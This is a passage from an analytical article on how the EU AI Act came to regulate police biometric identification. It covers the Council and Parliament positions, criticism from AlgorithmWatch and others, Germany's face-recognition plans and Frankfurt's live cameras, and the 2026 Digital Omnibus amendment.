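- Police would register their high-risk systems in a section of the EU database that the public cannot see, and would enter fewer details.
- When they monitored a system or reported a serious incident, they would not have to hand over "sensitive operational data".
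- Manufacturers, who must keep checking how their products perform after the sale, would not receive such data either.

A face recognition system might keep confusing two brothers, leading police to arrest the wrong one. If the force treats the case file as sensitive, the manufacturer may never learn enough to fix the fault. Police have good reason to keep an open investigation secret, but less reason to hide a database entry, which might only reveal that a force uses a certain product. Still, the non-public section of the database brought the Council closer to Parliament's position, since the Council had originally wanted to exempt police from registration altogether.

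Police officers had lobbied for some of this. Senior officers had set up an informal group called the European Clearing Board. According to a document quoted in Statewatch's *Automating Authority*, the group's work led to "important changes in the Council position", including exceptions to the publication of AI systems. Lobbyists like to claim success, so the document is better evidence of what the group wanted than of what it achieved.

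| | Parliament, June 2023 | Council's paper, December 2023 | Adopted AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biometric categorisation by sensitive characteristics | Ban, with a narrow exception based on consent | Ban, except for a direct link to a specific crime or threat | Ban, except for labelling or filtering lawful data and "categorizing" in law enforcement |
| Emotion recognition | Ban at work, in education, in policing and at borders | Ban at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons | As in the Council's paper |
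| Predictive policing | Ban on predictions from profiling, location or past crimes | Ban on investigating a person solely because of a prediction | Ban on predictions based solely on profiling or personality traits |
| Scraping of face images | Ban | Ban | Ban |
| Live identification by police | Ban without exceptions | Three purposes; 19 offences; four-year threshold | Three purposes, with missing persons added; 16 offences; four-year threshold |
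| Permission in urgent cases | Not applicable | Request within 48 hours | Request within 24 hours |
| National security | Exemption for military systems only | Member states keep their powers; exemption for military and defence systems | As in the Council's paper, plus systems exclusively for national security |
| Second human check on a match | Always | Police, border and asylum authorities can skip it where the law considers it disproportionate | As in the Council's paper |
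| Registration by police | Public | Non-public section | Non-public section |

### Errors in the article and AlgorithmWatch's criticism

Henning introduces Article 5 as a list of uses that "should therefore be prohibited completely", a common shorthand that the text below it contradicts. Of the five practices that the Council's paper would have prohibited, only scraping had no exception or limiting condition other than the phrase in brackets. The legal analysis *Prohibited AI Practices under the EU AI Act* (2025) more accurately sorts the bans in Article 5 into absolute and relative ones. The distinction matters because both sides had accepted that Article 5 would contain most of these bans and were arguing about the exceptions.

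Henning's account of retrospective identification also needs correcting, because the adopted rule does not limit it to serious crimes. He had marked that part as unclear and warned that experts would decide some points only in later drafting.

The only critics he quotes are from AlgorithmWatch. Angela Müller, its head of policy, told netzpolitik.org that the governments seemed to have supported "some of the most foolish systems" imaginable. *AI Act drama*, a press release AlgorithmWatch issued in the middle of the talks, has almost the same sentence, with "most misguided" instead of "most foolish". Her German comment was probably translated back into English for the English article. In the press release, AlgorithmWatch also objected that lawmakers who had been negotiating for over 20 hours were in no state to decide on fundamental rights. The official's memory of starting on the prohibitions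 at dawn supports this complaint.

AlgorithmWatch's reaction to the deal was more mixed than the word "foolish" suggests. It welcomed a duty to assess effects on fundamental rights and a list of bans "considerably longer" than the Commission's, but objected to the exceptions for police, migration and national security. Henning mentions the longer list and the exceptions, but no government, police force or interior ministry explains in his article why it wanted the exceptions.

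The paper could not fill that gap, because it gives the Council's position as a whole and does not name the governments behind each demand. German readers could not tell whether their government, which had promised to keep biometric recognition out of public spaces, had asked for any of the exceptions or opposed them. The governments' names became public in January 2025, when Maggiore and colleagues published their findings from the minutes of the ambassadors' meetings, with netzpolitik.org as one of their media partners. The researchers name France most often and do not list Germany among the governments that asked for more police exceptions.

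## From the political deal to the final text and its use

### The rule on recorded footage

After the last trilogue, Henning wrote for netzpolitik.org that police could apparently use retrospective identification to look for convicted offenders and people suspected of a serious crime. This looked like a compromise between Parliament, which had wanted a judge to approve such searches, and the Council, which had wanted police only to notify the authorities that they were using such a system.

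Spain, then chairing the Council, had a full draft ready on 22 December. In January 2024 Svenja Hahn, a German liberal who had followed the law for her group in Parliament, objected that the draft departed from the deal on crucial points, as Table.Media's *AI Act* (2024) reported. She called the draft an "attack on civil rights" and compared the surveillance it could allow with China's, according to Biometric Update's *AI Act facial recognition loopholes are an 'attack on civil rights'*.

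Hahn also spoke to netzpolitik.org, and *EU*, an article in the magazine of the Swiss online shop Galaxus, summarises her remarks. She complained that the list of offences had disappeared, so police could use face recognition even for minor administrative offences. She also said the draft did not make clear when footage counts as "retrospective", and that a delay of a few minutes might be enough.

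Hahn's first complaint is slightly overstated, because the text requires a link to a criminal offence. Police could use it for shoplifting, though not for a parking ticket. Ella Jakubowska of EDRi gave the more worrying example of abortion in Poland, since each country decides what is a crime. Hahn's second complaint has some merit. The AI Act's definition of live identification includes "limited short delays", so that police cannot avoid the ban by waiting a moment, but it does not specify how many minutes count as short.

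It is harder to say whether the draft broke the deal. Parliament had announced in December that police could use the technology only in a targeted search for someone convicted or suspected of a serious crime. Galaxus points out that the Council's announcement did not mention this limit. Parliament's negotiators may have believed that the governments had agreed to this limit when the governments did not think so.

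Under the adopted rule, Article 26(10), police searching for a particular suspect or convicted offender must request permission from a judge, or from an administrative authority whose decision is binding and open to review by a court. They can request it for any criminal offence, however minor, either in advance or up to 48 hours after they start. If permission is refused, they must stop and delete the personal data linked to the search.

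But police need no permission for "the initial identification of a potential suspect based on objective and verifiable facts" directly linked to the offence. In the stolen bicycle example, suppose a camera has recorded the thief's face and the police want to know his name. The AI Act lets them run the picture through a database without permission because this is an initial identification. If they identify him and then want to scan footage from other stations to see where he went, they need permission. Parliament's press release of March 2024 mentioned judicial authorisation as a condition but left out this exception.

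The exception probably covers the most common use of the technology, and the one in which a mistake is most likely to affect a stranger. Police can argue that they show photographs to witnesses without a judge's permission, and that a judge has little to examine when the suspect is unknown. But a judge could still ask whether the offence is serious enough and the picture good enough to use. Urgency doesn't justify the exception either, because the 48 hours already cover urgent cases.

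Police must still record each use in the case file, and they may not make a decision that has adverse legal consequences for someone based only on the software's output. An officer who gets a match for the bicycle thief therefore needs other evidence before arresting him, though the article does not say how much.

### Germany's decision of January 2024

The member states' ambassadors were due to vote on the text on 2 February 2024, and it was unclear until a few days before whether Germany would agree. The KI Bundesverband (2024), a German association of AI companies, said on 26 January that it was following this "with some astonishment". It had objections, especially to the law's definition of AI, but asked whether the law's failure would do more damage than its adoption, since the European elections and the appointment of a new Commission could leave companies uncertain for months.

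The resistance came from the liberal FDP, the party of Hahn and digital minister Volker Wissing. The FDP wanted lighter duties for companies. According to Mangin's *Artificial intelligence*, Berlin and Paris also wanted to reopen the rules on general-purpose models.

On 30 January Wissing announced that Germany would vote in favour. He called the result "an acceptable compromise" and said he had achieved improvements for small and medium-sized companies. Table.Media wrote that he had wanted a different AI Act but had been unable to secure it. Three days later the ambassadors approved the text unanimously, according to the German economics ministry, BMWK (2024). Parliament approved it in March and the Council in May.

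None of this helped Hahn, as the 48-hour rule and the exception for a first identification were in the January draft and remain in the adopted law. The only gains Wissing named were for companies. Germany had told the Council in 2022 that EU law must not rule out retrospective identification, so the government got what it had asked for on this point.

### Loopholes and stricter national rules

In December, Henning had reported AlgorithmWatch's complaint about loopholes. AlgorithmWatch repeated it on the day of Parliament's final vote in *EU Parliament votes on AI Act* (Vieth-Ditlmann and Aszódi, 2024), which said member states would have to plug "glaring loopholes". EDRi's *The future of our fight against biometric mass surveillance* (2024) called the law "disappointingly full of holes" but also pointed to "silver linings".

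The AI Act sets only minimum limits on police use of biometric identification. For live identification, Article 5 lets each member state decide whether its police may use the exceptions, and a state that wants them must first write the details into national law. For retrospective identification, Article 26(10) lets member states pass "more restrictive laws". Both options were in the Council paper that netzpolitik.org published, but Henning's summary mentions neither.

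This permission matters because, according to the first recital of the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2024), member states may not restrict the use of AI systems unless the law expressly allows it. Without the two clauses, a company that sells face recognition could have argued that a German ban was an illegal barrier to trade.

"Loophole" is therefore a slightly misleading word for the exceptions on live identification, because they have no effect unless national lawmakers act. The word fits retrospective identification better, because the AI Act requires no permission for the first search, and an older, more general power in national law may already allow that search. In both cases, the police's power to search has to come from national law, not the AI Act.

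The reply is politically weak because the governments that asked for exceptions in Brussels are the ones that would have to propose stricter rules at home. In its open letter of March 2024, AlgorithmWatch (2024) urged members of the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, to tighten the rules on both live and retrospective identification. A week after the European Parliament's vote, *Anonymität erhalten* (Domscheit-Berg, Sitte and colleagues, 2024), a motion by Die Linke, called for a national ban on face recognition in public.

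The Bundestag could not have closed every gap even if it had wanted to, because policing in Germany is mostly a matter for the sixteen federal states. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, which litigates over civil liberties, recommended adding a ban on live and retrospective matching to the federal data protection act. It admitted that this would bind state authorities only to a limited extent. The ban would apply to state police when they investigate a crime, but apparently not when they try to prevent one.

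Austria made a more basic objection on record when the governments adopted the law, saying that rules on surveillance did not belong in an instrument for regulating a market. Die Linke took this up in a second motion, *Für öffentliche Räume ohne automatisierte biometrische Erkennungssysteme* (Vogtschmidt, Bünger and colleagues, 2026), and predicted that the law's many references to national rules would leave Europe without a common standard. The lawmakers had seen part of the problem. A recital cites the EU's power over data protection, as well as its power over the internal market, as the basis for the restrictions on police biometrics. That answers the formal objection, but the rules will still differ from country to country.

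### Face recognition in Germany since 2024

#### Searching the internet for a face

The first German attempt to extend these powers came within weeks of the AI Act entering into force in August 2024. The government's "security package" would have let the Federal Criminal Police Office and the Federal Police compare faces and voices with publicly accessible material online. One expert statement to the Bundestag called this a considerable interference with fundamental rights. Another found the conditions for using face recognition too vague and warned against rushing, since the Constitutional Court was about to rule on the law governing the Federal Criminal Police Office.

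The Bundestag passed the package, but the Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments, blocked the part with the new police powers. The migration measures went through, according to heise online's *Digital dragnet*.

The next government tried again. Its interior minister, Alexander Dobrindt, had two draft laws prepared, dated 26 June 2025, and netzpolitik.org published them on 23 July. heise online's *Massive criticism of Dobrindt's new edition of the "security package"* reported that an alliance including Amnesty International and the Chaos Computer Club, an association of hackers, called on the government to drop the plan. In March 2026 the justice ministry added a draft that would allow the same kind of search in criminal investigations. The cabinet approved the drafts that spring and sent them to the Bundestag. *Überwachungspläne* (2026), by the civil liberties group Aktion Freiheit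 statt Angst, appealed to the Social Democrats there to stop their own justice minister.

Dobrindt argues that the state needs these tools against terrorists and serious criminals. In osna.fm's *Using Big Data and Biometrics to Tackle Serious Crime* he says that biometric matching would let the police and the domestic intelligence service check and identify wanted people precisely. The police could, for example, match a suspect's photograph to a stranger's online holiday picture that shows the same man in the background. The intelligence service's position is different because work that is purely about national security falls outside the AI Act.

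In *Stellungnahme zum „Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse in der Polizeiarbeit“*, Sombetzki and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) replied for AlgorithmWatch that the drafts breach EU law and fall short of the constitution's minimum requirements. AlgorithmWatch's argument about EU law depends on the search needing a database of faces. Software cannot look through the whole internet afresh each time somebody uploads a photograph, so somebody has to collect the pictures beforehand, convert each face into a set of measurements and store the result. A study AlgorithmWatch commissioned in 2025 concluded that the search is impractical without such a database, and the AI Act bans AI systems that build face databases by untargeted scraping.

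The Bundestag's research service largely agreed about the technology in January 2026, according to Vogtschmidt and colleagues, but it described several ways in which a database might still be legal:

- The ban covers only faces, so police could collect voices or recordings of how people walk.
- Police could collect pictures for one particular investigation, which would not be untargeted.
- They could build the database with software that does not count as AI.

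This makes AlgorithmWatch's verdict too sweeping, though it is probably right about the most useful version of the tool. Police who collect pictures from one extremist forum to find one suspect have a decent legal argument. But to find anyone who has ever appeared in a photograph online, they need the kind of database the AI Act was supposed to prevent.

#### Live cameras in Frankfurt

In the summer of 2025, Hesse became the first German state to use live face recognition in regular operation, in the district around Frankfurt's main station. Vogtschmidt and colleagues call this the bursting of a dam and link to netzpolitik.org's report on it. The AI Act's prohibitions had applied since February 2025, so the cameras had to fall under one of the exceptions from the start, and Hesse had to authorize their use in its own police law.

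The motion describes the exceptions as wider than they are. It says police may use live identification to find a person merely suspected of "a criminal offence", and does not mention the list of 16 offences or the four-year threshold. It also cites the wrong part of Article 5, apparently because it uses the numbering of an earlier draft.

EDRi's *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* (2024) warned that the exceptions might help to legitimise live face recognition. A year later, the German state of Hesse was using it in Frankfurt's station district, which is consistent with the warning but doesn't prove it right. German police had already tested face recognition at Berlin's Südkreuz station in 2017, before the AI Act existed, and the Act narrowed what Hesse could do. It may have made the political decision easier by providing a list of purposes that already had Europe's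 approval, but nobody can tell from one station district whether Hesse would have gone ahead without it.

Police also used the technology elsewhere without waiting for new powers. Police in Saxony admitted that they had used face recognition in 21 cases, according to the headline of a 2024 netzpolitik.org report cited in the motion.

#### The implementing bill

Every member state has to name authorities to supervise the AI Act. Germany's bill gives most of this work to the Federal Network Agency, which also regulates telecoms and energy networks. In Science Media Center's *KI-Regulierung und deutsche Umsetzung des AI Act*, the law professor Philipp Hacker welcomed the idea of a single point of contact for companies.

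The bill would also have been an obvious place for stricter national rules. According to Vogtschmidt and colleagues, the version approved by the cabinet contained no limits on remote biometric identification. They asked the government to use both of the AI Act's options and propose a ban. This omission gives the police no new powers, but it leaves the AI Act's minimum as the only AI-specific limit while the interior ministry works on wider powers in separate laws.

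#### The site in parliamentary papers

A paper by the Bundestag's research service refers readers to netzpolitik.org for the text of the 2025 police drafts. A footnote gives the drafts' date and names the site as their publisher. Die Linke's 2026 motion links to five of the site's articles, on subjects from the security package to the spread of commercial face search engines.

The research service's footnote is better evidence of the site's value than a quotation by Die Linke, which agrees with netzpolitik.org about surveillance and so has reason to quote it. The research service works for members of all parties. It needed the drafts, which it could read on the site without accepting the site's opinion of them.

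### The 2026 amendment

In 2026 the EU changed the AI Act for the first time, through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Parliament and the Council reached a deal on 7 May. In *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie*, Köver (2026) and Denis Glismann reported that the deal would weaken some duties for industry and postpone them considerably, and that it added a ban on AI tools for making sexualised deepfakes. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley (2026).

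SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) explains that the AI Act's general starting date is still 2 August 2026, but that later dates now apply to high-risk systems. Systems that are high-risk because of their use, including remote biometric identification, have until 2 December 2027. AI built into regulated products such as toys has until August 2028.

In its press release *AI Act* (2026), the European Parliament presented the changes as support for companies that keeps the law's main provisions. But the delay also helps the police, because the requirement to ask for permission in Article 26(10) is one of the duties for users of high-risk systems and moves to December 2027 with the rest. That is almost four years after Hahn's objection. Until then, only national law and data protection law govern police searches of recorded footage.

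Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the amendment from the opposite side to the civil liberties groups. She considers the demands on high-risk systems excessive and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because, in her view, they only gave Brussels more time. The complaint is fair from the perspective of a company that will face much the same duties in 2027, but the postponement makes a real difference to anyone the software wrongly identifies before then.

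The existing prohibitions stayed in place. Die Linke had wanted Germany to use the negotiations to seek an EU-wide moratorium on biometric recognition in public spaces, but the amendment does not include one. The new ban, which covers software that makes people appear naked in pictures without their consent, took effect on 2 December 2026. That day Köver (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, reported that users of such a service need only an email address and an ordinary portrait of the victim, and that the first few pictures are free. She also asked who would enforce the ban and how likely it was to work. The ban on scraping raises the same doubt. It has applied since February 2025, but Die Linke's motion still lists face search engines such as PimEyes and Clearview AI among the tools that the authorities have failed to stop.
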